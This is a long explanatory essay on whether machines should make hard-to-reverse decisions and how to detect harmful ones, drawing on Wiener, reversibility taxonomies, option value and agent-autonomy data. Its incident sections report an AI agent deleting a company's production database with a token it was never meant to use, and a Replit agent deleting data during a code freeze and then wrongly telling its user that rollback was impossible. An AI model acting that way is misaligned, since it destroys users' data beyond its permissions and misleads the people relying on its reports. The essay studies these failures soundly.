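# Trusting machines with decisions that are hard to reverse, and detecting when their decisions do more harm than good

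## The question and the terms it needs

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in 1960 by the mathematician Norbert Wiener, was an early warning about letting machines take actions that can't be undone. It raised two questions that engineers, lawyers and officials still face. Should people let a machine make a decision that is hard to reverse, meaning that nobody can undo its effects without unacceptable expense or harm? And how would anyone find out that the machine's decisions were doing more harm than good? Here, "machine" includes software that applies a benefits agency's rules, statistical models that score patients or loan applicants, self-driving vehicles, and AI systems that run code and send messages.

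Wiener argued against the common reassurance that nothing comes out of a machine except what someone put into it, so people can always step in and change its course. His counter-example was a checkers program that used past games to adjust the weight it gave to different features of the board. After ten to twenty hours of play, it could beat the person who had programmed it. He granted that people might in principle understand any machine they build sooner or later, but he worried that a machine that works faster than its operators can finish the job before they understand what it is doing. Their criticism then comes too late to be useful, just as a driver can see a wall too late to brake.

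To avert a disaster, an operator needs a control that works and needs to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because he cannot feel where his limbs are. He also imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output. The owner could have stopped the line on any day, but he goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he is making bottles nobody will buy. Nothing in the factory is fast by human standards, but a machine can do this kind of harm if its effects build up before the operator learns of them.

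Wiener's warning, which comes near the end of the article, applies to machines that people cannot effectively interfere with once they have started, because the action is "so fast and irrevocable that we have not the data to ..." before it is over. People who use such a machine, he wrote, had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really desire. He plainly doubted that people are good at this, but he did not claim that nobody should build such machines, or that a person must approve each thing they do. One of his illustrations is W. W. Jacobs's story of the monkey's paw, in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation money for his son's death in a factory. The article contains no measurements, and most of its cases are fables or thought experiments, so its argument rests on reasoning.

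### Degrees of delegation

People can usually choose how much to delegate to a machine, not just whether to run it. Engineers have drawn up scales with as many as ten levels of delegation, but four are enough for most purposes.

| Degree of delegation | Everyday example | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The machine advises | A navigation app proposes a road; the driver turns the wheel | The car stays on its course |
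| The machine acts after approval | An assistant program drafts a meeting invitation and waits for its user to press "send" | The invitation stays a draft |
| The machine acts unless someone vetoes | A phone shows a notice that it will install an update at 2 a.m. unless its owner postpones it | The phone installs the update |
| The machine acts alone | A spam filter moves a message out of the inbox | The message goes, and the owner may never hear of it |

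Approval and veto differ in what happens when the person does nothing, though the person may see the same proposal on the same screen in both cases. If a distracted user doesn't respond, an invitation that needs approval isn't sent, but an update that goes ahead unless vetoed is installed. A single scale is also too simple, because it implies that the person loses whatever control the machine gains. It treats a task as one unit, when a system might collect and analyse information alone and only advise on the final choice.

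With a *human in the loop*, a machine's decision takes effect only after a person approves it. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene. The draft invitation has a human in the loop. The phone update has a human on the loop if the owner looks at the phone, and the spam filter usually has neither.

Not all writers draw the line there. The law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, count anyone "involved in a single, particular algorithmic decision" as in the loop, and reserve "on the loop" for someone who oversees the decision-making process. They adopt this definition because most regulators think in those terms, but criticise it for leaving out the many other ways people shape such systems.

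*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) takes a more formal approach, modelling the machine as a program that pauses at certain points to put a query to a person. A query is "real" if different answers leave different sets of results possible, and the power to halt the program does not count. With no real queries, the person is doing "trivial monitoring". If there is exactly one, and its answer is the output, the interaction is an "endpoint action". All other cases are "involved interactions".

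Chiodo and colleagues use a route planner as an example. A driver who can only accept or reject one proposed route is monitoring, a driver who picks from several routes performs an endpoint action, and a driver who works through destinations, departure times and stops with the program is in an involved interaction. Formally, answering twenty yes-or-no questions is equivalent to making one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (more than a million) options, but they point out that a person can manage the questions far more easily than the list.

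The driver with one route to accept or reject is in the loop by the approval test, because nothing happens without her consent. Chiodo and colleagues would put her on the loop, because all she can do is stop the process. The approval test depends on what happens by default, while their definition depends on how much a person's answer can change the result. An official who signs off a machine's decisions all day may therefore pass the approval test and still have very little influence over their content.

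### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

Whatever degree of delegation the designers choose, users decide how much to rely on the machine in practice. A driver who takes every turn a navigation app proposes is in effect letting it choose the route, even though the app only gives advice. People *rely* on a machine when they act on its output. They *trust* it when they are willing to be exposed to its errors, and it is *trustworthy* if it deserves that trust.

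The idea of trust as willingness goes back to Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, who in 1995 described it as a willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by the engineers Lee and See, quotes this as the most widely accepted definition but instead treats trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach her goals when the outcome is uncertain and she is vulnerable. Lee and See object that a willingness is already an intention to act, and that workload, confidence in one's own skill and other things besides trust also move people to act. An operator can trust an automatic controller and still not have time to switch it on. It seems equally possible for an overworked clerk to rely on a program he distrusts. On either definition, how often people use a machine is a poor measure of how far they trust it.

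Lee and See begin with accidents in which people trusted automation too much. The pilots of an Airbus A320 trusted the autopilot and did not take over as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not step in when the automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Some paper-mill operators made the opposite mistake, rejecting automatic controllers and so losing much of the benefit.

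All these cases lacked *calibrated trust*, which means trust, and with it reliance, that matches how reliable the system is at the task in hand. Lee and See draw it as the diagonal of a graph of a person's trust against the machine's capability, with overtrust above the line and distrust below it. They add two properties. Resolution is how finely trust varies with capability; it is poor when a large drop in capability produces only a slight drop in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function or moment rather than to the machine as a whole.

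Trust can be well calibrated on average and still lack specificity, which is easy to overlook. Suppose a program handles routine payments correctly 99 times in 100 and disputed payments 70 times in 100. If one payment in ten is disputed, the program is right about 96 times in 100 overall. A clerk who has 96 per cent confidence in every output has calibrated his trust to the program's average accuracy, but he overtrusts it on every disputed payment.

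Calibration also differs from general wariness. Lee and See cite an experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman in which, when the automation's reliability stayed constant, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, compared with 18.7 per cent for people who scored low. A single result is weak evidence, but it fits Lee and See's suggestion that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to a particular machine.

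Lee and See also label the capability axis of their graph "trustworthiness". But capability alone isn't enough to make a machine trustworthy when its decisions are hard to reverse. Capability is how often the machine succeeds, and someone deciding whether to be exposed to its errors also needs to know how much harm an error would do. Elsewhere in the review, Lee and See say that people can base trust on performance (what the machine does), process (how it does it) or purpose (why its designers built it), and that trust based on only one of these tends to be fragile.

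### AI agents and what they do unattended

The checkers program could act only on a board. An AI *agent* is an AI system with tools that let it act more widely, for example by running code, sending messages or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent works in a loop. It plans a step, takes it, checks the result and adjusts the plan until it finishes the task or needs a person. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of receipts from a business trip in *Trustworthy agents in practice*. The agent reads each photograph, finds the amount and the vendor, picks a category and files the claim. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, the agent might stop and ask whether to look up the expenses policy.

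A user can set different degrees of delegation for different actions by the same agent. In Anthropic's products, she can let the agent read her calendar freely, require approval before it sends an invitation, and block other actions. In Claude Code, the company's programming agent, she can also approve a whole plan at the start instead of each step. Anthropic added this option because users sometimes stop paying attention to repeated approval requests.

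Most of what is known about how much agents do alone comes from the companies that sell them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) by customers' agents and used Claude to classify them. About 73 per cent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, which is a looser standard than approval of each action. Only 0.8 per cent, or roughly 8,000 calls, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The researchers could not tell whether some of the actions were simulations or whether a person reviewed the work later.

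In Claude Code, the median stretch of work without a stop lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, the stretch grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. New users let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40 per cent. Yet the experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 per cent of turns against 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise, from in the loop to on the loop, as they gain experience.

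OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, later reported heavier use of agents among its own research staff. The September instalment of its *Research acceleration* (2026) says that by mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Before June, agents had run for less time than people worked. People had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

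A November instalment followed. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), a press account of it, reports that each researcher ran the equivalent of 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day in October, 11 times the May level. At their busiest, two-thirds of the researchers had four or more agents running at once, which must leave less of one person's attention for each. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13 to 35 per cent on four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI cautioned that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers choose to delegate.

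Other firms seem less sure. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports a survey by the trade publication VentureBeat of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In July, 75 per cent let agents make some changes to live systems based on automated checks alone, or were preparing to within a year. In August, the figure was 56 per cent. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, and the question combines firms that already do this with firms that only intend to.

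### Three open questions

Should a machine, a person, or some combination of the two make a decision that is hard to reverse? Crootof and colleagues note the debate over whether to delegate "certain weighty or irreversible decisions" to machines, but they don't take a side, partly because, they say, they generally disagree with each other. Anyone arguing for keeping people in charge has to establish what a person adds, and whether the person who signs off on the decision actually adds it.

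How does anyone find out that a machine's decisions are bad? The owner of the bottle factory had a warehouse full of evidence and still learned too late. Other decisions leave much less evidence, and some of them are counter-productive even though every gauge on the machine reads normal. A decision is counter-productive if it serves its stated goal worse than an available alternative would have.

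Wiener also considered how much a record of good decisions proves. A chess player, he observed, judges an opponent from past games, but has to decide how much of the past still counts, because styles of play change. The problem is harder in war. To train a machine on enough real experience of push-button war, people would probably have to wipe out humanity first, and the techniques would have changed before they had finished collecting it. Commanders would have to train it on war games instead, and if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules while the country was destroyed. Few decisions are that extreme, but anyone who cites a machine's past successes as a reason to let it act alone has to say how many there were, in what conditions they occurred, and whether the same machine would be making the new decisions.

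## What makes a decision hard to reverse

How hard a decision is to reverse depends on who has to undo it, how much work or money that takes, and how soon they have to act. For example, until late April 2026, customers of Railway, a company that hosts databases for other firms, had 48 hours to undo the deletion of a storage volume if they deleted it from Railway's dashboard. If their software deleted it through Railway's API, which lets outside programs send commands to the company's systems, they had no way to undo it. Railway's engineers might still have been able to, because the company keeps offsite copies in case a data centre fails. Railway's Abdelwahab described these arrangements in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, after an AI agent had deleted a customer's data.

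### Restoration and compensation

*Restoration* returns the affected state to exactly what it was before the decision. *Compensation* makes up for the decision's effects without returning to the earlier state. For example, if an airline cancels a passenger's flight to a wedding and refunds her fare, she gets her money back but still misses the wedding.

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply this distinction to AI agents. They call an action reversible if another action cancels it exactly, as deleting a new file cancels its creation. An action is compensable if nothing cancels it exactly but a further step leaves the world in an acceptable state. Their examples are sending a correction after a mistaken email and cancelling a booking for a fee. An action is irreversible if no such step exists or if the cost of taking it is prohibitive, as with a settled payment or the deletion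 of the only copy of some data. The idea comes from database theory, where Garcia-Molina and Salem described a similar scheme for long transactions in 1987.

Zhai and colleagues conclude from these definitions that the cost of changing course depends on what the agent has already done, and that better planning cannot remove it afterwards. Even a more capable model can't unsend an email, for example. Giving the agent different tools or putting the irreversible steps last does help. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is more a clarification than a discovery. The definitions also leave "acceptable" and "prohibitive" to someone's judgement. A £50 cancellation fee is minor for a company but may be prohibitive for a traveller with £60 in her account.

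### Five classes of action

A stricter test comes from Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, which sets three conditions for exact restoration:

- Someone or something recorded the earlier state in full before it changed.
- The actor can already write that state back without another person's help.
- No outsider has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

A log of every change to a customer's file might meet the condition about records and still fail the other two. The log shows the old address, but the clerk may lack permission to restore it, and the bank may already have sent a card to the new one.

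Waghmare and Sufi use these conditions to sort the tools that agents use into five classes. They classify each tool by what happens when it works as requested, ignoring malfunctions. An action with several effects takes the class of its worst effect.

| Class | What recovery takes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because nothing outside the agent changed | Reading records from a database |
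| R1, restorable | The actor writes back the recorded state, which no outsider has observed | Saving a new version of a file in a version history, then withdrawing it |
| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable state at a bounded cost | Adding a table to a database, then removing it |
| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Closing a browser tab that holds unsaved text |
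| R4, irreversible | Nothing recalls the effect or makes up for it | Sending confidential text to an outsider |

By default, they would let an agent act alone in the first two classes, notifying its user of R1 actions, and never in R4.

Waghmare and Sufi then tried some of the undo steps and found that the results of several depended on the circumstances. Withdrawing a saved version normally worked, but when the programmer was halfway through merging two lines of work, the same command restored the files and lost the markers that recorded the unfinished merge. Removing a database table sometimes left behind an empty internal table, which is harmless but is the difference between R1 and R2.

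The results of closing a tab varied. When the researchers reopened a closed tab, unsaved text in a plain text box came back in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and text in a richer editor was lost in all three. The test set-ups differed between browsers, so the browsers themselves may not explain the difference. Even so, people can't tell whether an action can be undone from its name alone.

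Their registry covers 536 tools on 20 servers, the programs through which agents reach outside services:

| Class | Tools | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No effect (R0) | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable (R1) | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable (R2) | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover (R3) | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible (R4) | 115 | 21.5% |

Most of the tools change nothing. Of the 203 that do change something, more than half are in R4, which suggests that tools with effects are more often irreversible than easy to undo. But the researchers wrote these draft labels with AI assistance, and the counts cover available tools, not how often agents use them.

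Sufi reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148, leaving two unrated for lack of evidence. His ratings matched the registry's in 75 cases, were higher in 67 and lower in six. He disagreed with the registry most about restorable actions. Of the 31 tools that the registry put in R1, he left one there and moved the other 30 to a higher class. The differences came partly from assumptions about whether outsiders might see a change and who would carry out the recovery, and the three conditions depend on both.

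The 75 matches don't measure the registry's accuracy, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge. The reviewer was a co-author, and for 139 of the tools, he approved ratings in batches that an AI system had proposed, some of which contained mistakes. The exercise shows that the middle classes need clearer definitions, but not which set of labels is right.

### The undo window and the detection lag

The *undo window* is the time after a decision during which someone can still reverse it without unacceptable expense or harm. The *detection lag* is the time between a bad decision and when someone able to act on it learns that it was bad. If the lag is longer than the window, the decision is irreversible in practice, even if the software has an undo button.

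In *Postgres DB Recovery* (shawn-gay, 2026), a Railway customer reported in May 2026 that they had deleted the wrong volume a few minutes earlier. An automated reply pointed to an emailed link that they could use within 48 hours to restore it. If the customer had deleted the volume at 7 p.m. on a Friday and noticed at 9 a.m. on Monday, 62 hours later, the link would have expired.

Reacting quickly doesn't help if there is no period in which a deletion can be undone. On 13 April 2026 another customer (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgres volume lost*) had used the API to delete a volume in production (the live system that a business runs on). A Railway employee replied that deletions made through the API were immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made in the dashboard.

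By definition, the lag ends only when someone *able to act* knows about the error. A caseworker who spots an error but can't edit the record hasn't ended the lag. The owner of Wiener's bottle factory could have stopped the line at any time, but his lag was still six months.

Some decisions can be reversed until a particular event happens, however long that takes. A sender can withdraw a message until the recipient opens it, for example. Other decisions become harder to reverse gradually, as people build on the result and undoing it starts to damage their work. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files. After an agent edited a file, a second edit changed a separate paragraph, and the researchers then restored the copy they had saved before the agent began. In all four files, this removed both the agent's mistake and the later, legitimate edit. A method that compared the versions and removed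 only the agent's change kept the later edit. Where both edits had changed the same line, the method stopped and left the file as it was.

An organisation can make a decision more reversible by allowing more time to undo it, which is the purpose of many safeguards, or by finding out sooner that it should be undone.

### A formal measure: relative reachability

Researchers at DeepMind have put the idea of degrees of reversibility into mathematics. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wanted a simulated agent to avoid needless damage without its programmers having to list every kind of damage in advance. They began by measuring how easily an agent can get from one state of its world, x, to another, y:

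R(x; y) = max over π of E[γ^N]

Here π is a policy (a rule for choosing actions), and N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy. E is the average over chance events, and γ is a discount factor above 0 and at most 1. If γ is 1, R is the probability that the agent ever reaches y under the best policy available. If γ is 0.99, a state one step away scores 0.99 and a state 100 steps away scores about 0.37, so a slow recovery counts as a partial loss.

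Relative reachability then compares the current state, s, with a baseline state, s′, which in the simplest version is where the world would be if the agent had done nothing:

d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

The sum runs over every state x in the set S, and |S| is the number of states. d is the average amount by which the agent's behaviour has made states harder to reach. Taking the maximum with zero means that making one state easier to reach doesn't offset making another harder to reach.

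One test world is a small grid in which a box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays stuck. On a slightly longer route, the agent pushes the box to the right. It can push the box back later, but the agent then ends up on the other side of the box, so neither route allows a return to the exact starting position. A cruder measure, which checks only whether the agent can return to the baseline state, gives both pushes the maximum penalty of 1, so the agent has no reason to take the longer route.

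Relative reachability penalizes the two pushes differently. Suppose, using invented figures, that the grid has 20 states, all reachable if the agent had done nothing, and that γ is 1. If pushing right makes 2 states unreachable and pushing down makes 14 unreachable, the penalties are 0.1 and 0.7. In Krakovna and colleagues' experiment, agents trained with the cruder measure pushed the box into the corner and scored 0, while agents trained with relative reachability scored close to the optimum of 1.

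At each step, the agent receives its reward for the task minus the penalty times a factor that the designers choose. With a suitable factor, the agent will walk around a vase in its path but still break eggs to make an omelette. This seems the right way to treat irreversible decisions generally, since many are worth making.

When an agent is penalized for irreversible changes, its behavior depends on the baseline against which those changes are measured. When Krakovna and colleagues used the starting state as the baseline, agents took a dish of sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it, because eating it was an irreversible change. When they used a world in which the agent had never acted, some agents rescued a vase from the belt, collected the reward, and put it back to be smashed. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that one step avoided both problems. Measuring reversibility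 therefore requires a *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened if the decision had been different.

Nobody can apply the exact formula to a benefits office. It requires comparing every pair of states, which Krakovna and colleagues say is impractical in anything more complex than a grid world. It also weights every state equally, but people care much more about keeping some options open than others.

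### Four hard cases

Deleting a message after its recipient has read it removes it from the sender's screen, but the recipient still knows what it said, so checking the sender's outbox isn't enough to tell whether the harm has been undone. Waghmare and Sufi put the deliberate delivery of content to outsiders in R4 even if the sender can delete the stored message. Zhai and colleagues count a sent email as compensable, because the sender can follow it with a correction. Both can be right, depending on the harm. A second email fixes nearly all the harm from a wrong meeting time, but it can't undo the disclosure of a patient's diagnosis, because the recipient has learned something true.

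A series of small, reversible steps can add up to dependence. Suppose a housing office hands one more type of letter to a program each week, and could take that type back the following week. After two years, nobody in the office can write the letters. On the formal measure, this can't happen if every step really is reversible, because an office that can always get from each state to the one before can get from the last state to the first. So the steps must have been less reversible than they looked. Perhaps the work of undoing them added up, since taking back one type of letter takes a morning and taking back a hundred is a project. Or perhaps the early steps became irreversible when the last experienced clerk retired, and nobody noticed because the office considered only the latest step. Approving each step separately misses both problems, so someone has to assess the whole series.

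Refusing to act can also permanently remove an option. When a program declines a donated kidney on a patient's behalf, the only change on any computer is a line in a log, but the kidney goes to someone else. Waghmare and Sufi's classes apply to actions that an agent takes, so a refusal has no class. Relative reachability also handles refusals poorly, because its usual baseline is doing nothing, so doing nothing incurs no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash that spilled any coffee in the car, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. They suggest a better baseline, such as following the road, but admit that it is hard to define one that works for every task. For the kidney, the sensible baseline is accepting it. Waiting for a person's approval is also a form of not acting,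 and the delay can do harm.

Finally, suppose a benefits agency wrongly stops a tenant's payments of £600 a month and repays all £1,800 three months later. An official who looked only at the agency's ledger, which is now correct, would call this restoration. But if the tenant missed her rent and her landlord evicted her in the second month, the repayment is compensation, and poor compensation. The landlord is an outsider who acted on the changed state, so the case fails Waghmare and Sufi's third condition. They also warn that a refund alone does not prove that an action's consequences were bounded, and that people can suffer serious harm before compensation arrives. The undo window for this decision probably closed when the rent fell due, long before the agency's deadline for correcting its records.

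In all four cases, the definition gives a reasonable answer only after someone has decided whose situation counts as the affected state. Software usually tracks its own records, so it can show a decision as undone when the people it affected are still worse off.

### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, described what happened to its data on Friday 24 April 2026 in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a post written just over a day later. According to Crane, the programming agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the company's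 data.

To delete the volume, the agent used an access token, a kind of password for programs, that it found in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token for managing web addresses and didn't know that it also allowed deletions. The volume held the production database, and Railway stored the volume's backups there too, so one command removed everything in nine seconds. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. That reply is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, since the agent produced it afterwards, but it fits the rest of the account.

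The most recent backup Crane could find was three months old. He restored it and spent Saturday helping his customers rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails, while people arrived to collect cars that the rental firms had no record of renting to them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

Reports differ on how much of its data PocketOS got back. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover the data from the last few months. That seems to describe the situation before Railway recovered the data, since the article mentions the months-old backup and the manual rebuilding but nothing later. On 27 April, Crane announced that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026)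 quotes the announcement and describes the data as restored "apparently in full". Abdelwahab wrote that the customer was running again with all its data, and a legal commentary on Mondaq also treats the data as recovered. PocketOS almost certainly got its database back, and probably all of it. However, the claim that nothing was missing comes from Railway, which had an interest in making it. Crane wrote only that they had recovered "the data".

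How reversible the deletion was depended on who was trying to reverse it. The agent had no way to undo it. Crane could only compensate, with an old copy and a weekend of manual work. Railway could restore the database, but the rental firms had still lost a Saturday morning. Nobody involved seems to have known all of this beforehand. Eleven days earlier, a Railway employee had told antjanlaban that the same command was permanent. The support thread then closed automatically, with no sign of a recovery.

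The recovery also gave at least one other customer the wrong idea of what Railway could undo. docrocket-mad (2026), in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, asked for the same help after a command run inside the database, rather than one sent to Railway's API, destroyed a business's records. The reply was that Railway's safeguards covered the deletion of a whole volume. This volume was intact, and Railway could not reverse commands that a customer ran inside it.

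### Replit, July 2025

The PocketOS agent treated an action as safer than it was. Nine months earlier, an agent made by the software company Replit had made the opposite mistake, describing a reversible action as permanent. It had deleted the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, when he had told it to change nothing. According to Lemkin, quoted by LatestLY, the agent then told him that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

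Lemkin could have learned this from Replit's own documentation. The Stack quotes a passage stating that a rollback returns a project to an earlier checkpoint and discards later changes, including changes to the database. Fortune (2025) reports Lemkin's view that the agent either fabricated its answer or lacked the right information about its recovery options. Fortune and Vanlightly's *Remediation* agree that he got the data back, but Fortune describes the recovery as manual, while *Remediation* describes it as a rollback that Lemkin performed against the agent's advice. Analytics India Magazine, however, reported as fact that there was no way to reverse the deletion.

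If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding, and new work or an expired checkpoint could then have made a recoverable loss permanent. A decision is reversible in practice only if someone knows how to reverse it. Two incidents can't establish how often agents misjudge whether a decision can be reversed, but they are reason enough not to rely on an agent's own assessment. A recovery procedure that someone has already tested is better evidence.

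### How many agent actions are irreversible?

Anthropic estimated in February 2026 that only 0.8 per cent of its customers' agent actions appeared irreversible, while Waghmare and Sufi classify 21.5 per cent of the tools in their registry as R4. These figures are compatible because the first measures what agents did and the second measures which tools they could have used. An agent may read a hundred files for every message it sends.

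Claude classified each tool call separately, and Anthropic could not link calls into sessions, so the estimate can't capture a slow build-up like the housing office's. The 0.8 per cent figure also applies only to single calls, and the chance that a whole task includes an irreversible action could be far higher. If each call independently had a 0.8 per cent chance of being irreversible, a task of 100 calls would include at least one irreversible action about 55 per cent of the time. The true figure is probably lower, because irreversible calls are likely to cluster in certain kinds of task.

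The share of calls that are hard to reverse also depends on the kind of work. Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where version histories make many changes easy to undo, and sampling by call gives extra weight to jobs with long runs of small edits. All the data came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic expects agents to spread into higher-stakes fields, which could raise the share.

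The estimate also depends on the definition. Zhai and colleagues would class Anthropic's example, an email to a customer, as compensable. A classifier given only the command that deleted PocketOS's volume could not have detected that Railway had offsite copies, or that the token's owner had never meant the token to be used for deleting anything. The percentage also gives a misdirected email the same weight as the loss of a company's entire database.

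## The argument for leaving irreversible decisions to people

If only 0.8 per cent of agents' actions are irreversible, as Anthropic estimated, people could approve every one of those actions and still leave the agents alone more than 99 per cent of the time. That makes a simple policy attractive, in which machines take the decisions that someone can undo and people take the rest. The argument for it has five premises:

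1. Machines make errors that their operators cannot foresee.
2. Nobody can correct an irreversible error afterwards.
3. A person will stop enough of these errors.
4. Checking costs less than it saves.
5. Some decisions need a person who answers for them, whatever the error rate.

The premises about errors and costs form a single argument, which fails if any of them is false. The premise about answering for decisions is a separate reason to keep a person involved, and would hold even if the machine made fewer mistakes.

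### Errors that nobody foresees

AI agents sometimes misread instructions that a colleague would have understood. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) cites two kinds of failure that Microsoft's testers identified. In one, a user asks an agent to "get rid of" a specific record and it deletes the entire database table. In the other, a user asks for advice on managing an employee's poor performance and the agent fires the employee.

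An agent's errors can also build on each other. If it makes an unchecked assumption at its second step, every later step depends on that assumption, and the agent typically keeps no record of what it didn't know. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian partly blame how developers test agents. Most tests score an agent on whether it finishes the task, so one that guesses a missing detail and happens to be right gets full marks, while one that stops to ask may get none. Some tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to act and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

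Operators may not need to foresee particular errors, though. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down, but it knows roughly how many will and sets its prices accordingly. A benefits agency that knows its program gets 5 per cent of cases wrong could likewise set money aside for appeals and repayments. People also make unforeseen mistakes, and they are still allowed to make decisions.

But insurance works because most losses are independent of each other and resemble past losses. Tired clerks make different mistakes, whereas every copy of a program with a faulty rule makes the same mistake in every file the rule applies to. An error rate also doesn't show how bad the worst error could be. PocketOS could have counted how often its agent's edits needed correcting and still not have learned that the agent might delete the company's database. So the premise holds in a weaker form. Operators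 can often estimate how frequently a machine will err, but they can't list the most harmful things it might do.

### Why permanence matters

Little follows from the apparent truism that nobody can correct an irreversible error, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein showed in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Every loss is in a sense permanent, because time runs in one direction. In Sunstein's example, someone who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Nor is permanence bad in itself. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but nobody takes special precautions to prevent it.

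Perhaps irreversibility only makes a loss larger. If so, an official who has already counted all the harm a mistake would do has no reason to give the mistake extra weight for being permanent.

Economists answer this objection by pointing out that an irreversible action, besides the damage it does, removes the chance to choose differently after learning more. Two papers on environmental planning worked out what that chance is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered projects whose environmental costs are uncertain, such as logging a redwood forest. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace an uncertain value with its average will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind taking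 risks.

### Option value

A simplified version of the forest problem, based on the OECD's *Quasi-option value*, shows where the extra value comes from. In each of two periods, the authorities can clear a forest for farming or preserve it. They know what the farmland is worth, but they won't know what the forest is worth until the second period. If they clear the forest now, they can't get it back.

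Suppose that clearing now is worth 200. Preserving the forest throughout is worth 320 if it turns out to contain something valuable, such as useful genetic material, and 60 if it doesn't, with even odds. Preserving it for one period and then clearing it is worth 140. (The 200 and the odds are invented; the other figures are the OECD's.)

An official who must commit today will clear the forest, because clearing yields 200 and preserving yields an average of 190. An official who can wait will keep the forest if it proves valuable, which yields 320, and clear it late if it doesn't, which yields 140. Waiting therefore yields an average of 230, which is 30 more than clearing today, even though clearing late brings in less.

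Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, expresses the value of keeping the choice open as a difference between two averages. If A is the value of preserving the forest throughout and B is the value of clearing it late, then:

option value = E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B])

E is the average over everything the authorities might learn. The first term, 230, is what they get on average if they choose after learning. The second, 190, is what they get if they preserve the forest for now but fix its later use in advance. The difference, 40, is the value of the information to someone who has not cleared the forest. (It exceeds the gain of 30 because the best commitment available today was clearing, at 200.) The value of the information can't be negative, because people can always ignore what they learn and choose as they would have anyway. Someone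 who has already cleared the forest may learn the same facts but can't use them.

The calculation uses only averages, so it applies both to cautious people and to those who are indifferent to risk. Option value arises under three conditions, which Sunstein takes from Fisher's later work: the costs and benefits are uncertain, the uncertainty is likely to shrink with time, and at least one of the alternatives is irreversible. The PocketOS deletion met all three. The agent was guessing what the volume contained, Crane could have told it within a few minutes, and neither of them could reverse the command.

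Waiting has this extra value only if there is a prospect of learning. If the authorities will know no more about the forest next year than they do now, they should choose today. This limits the argument for human review, because holding a decision for a person helps only if the person knows something relevant or can find it out.

Some information comes only from acting. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed knowledge would arrive with time whether or not a development went ahead. A benefits agency may discover its program's faults only by running the program. In that case, refusing to use it keeps the option open but leaves the agency ignorant of the faults. The agency can still learn about them by first running the program on decisions it can undo, or by recording the program's decisions without acting on them.

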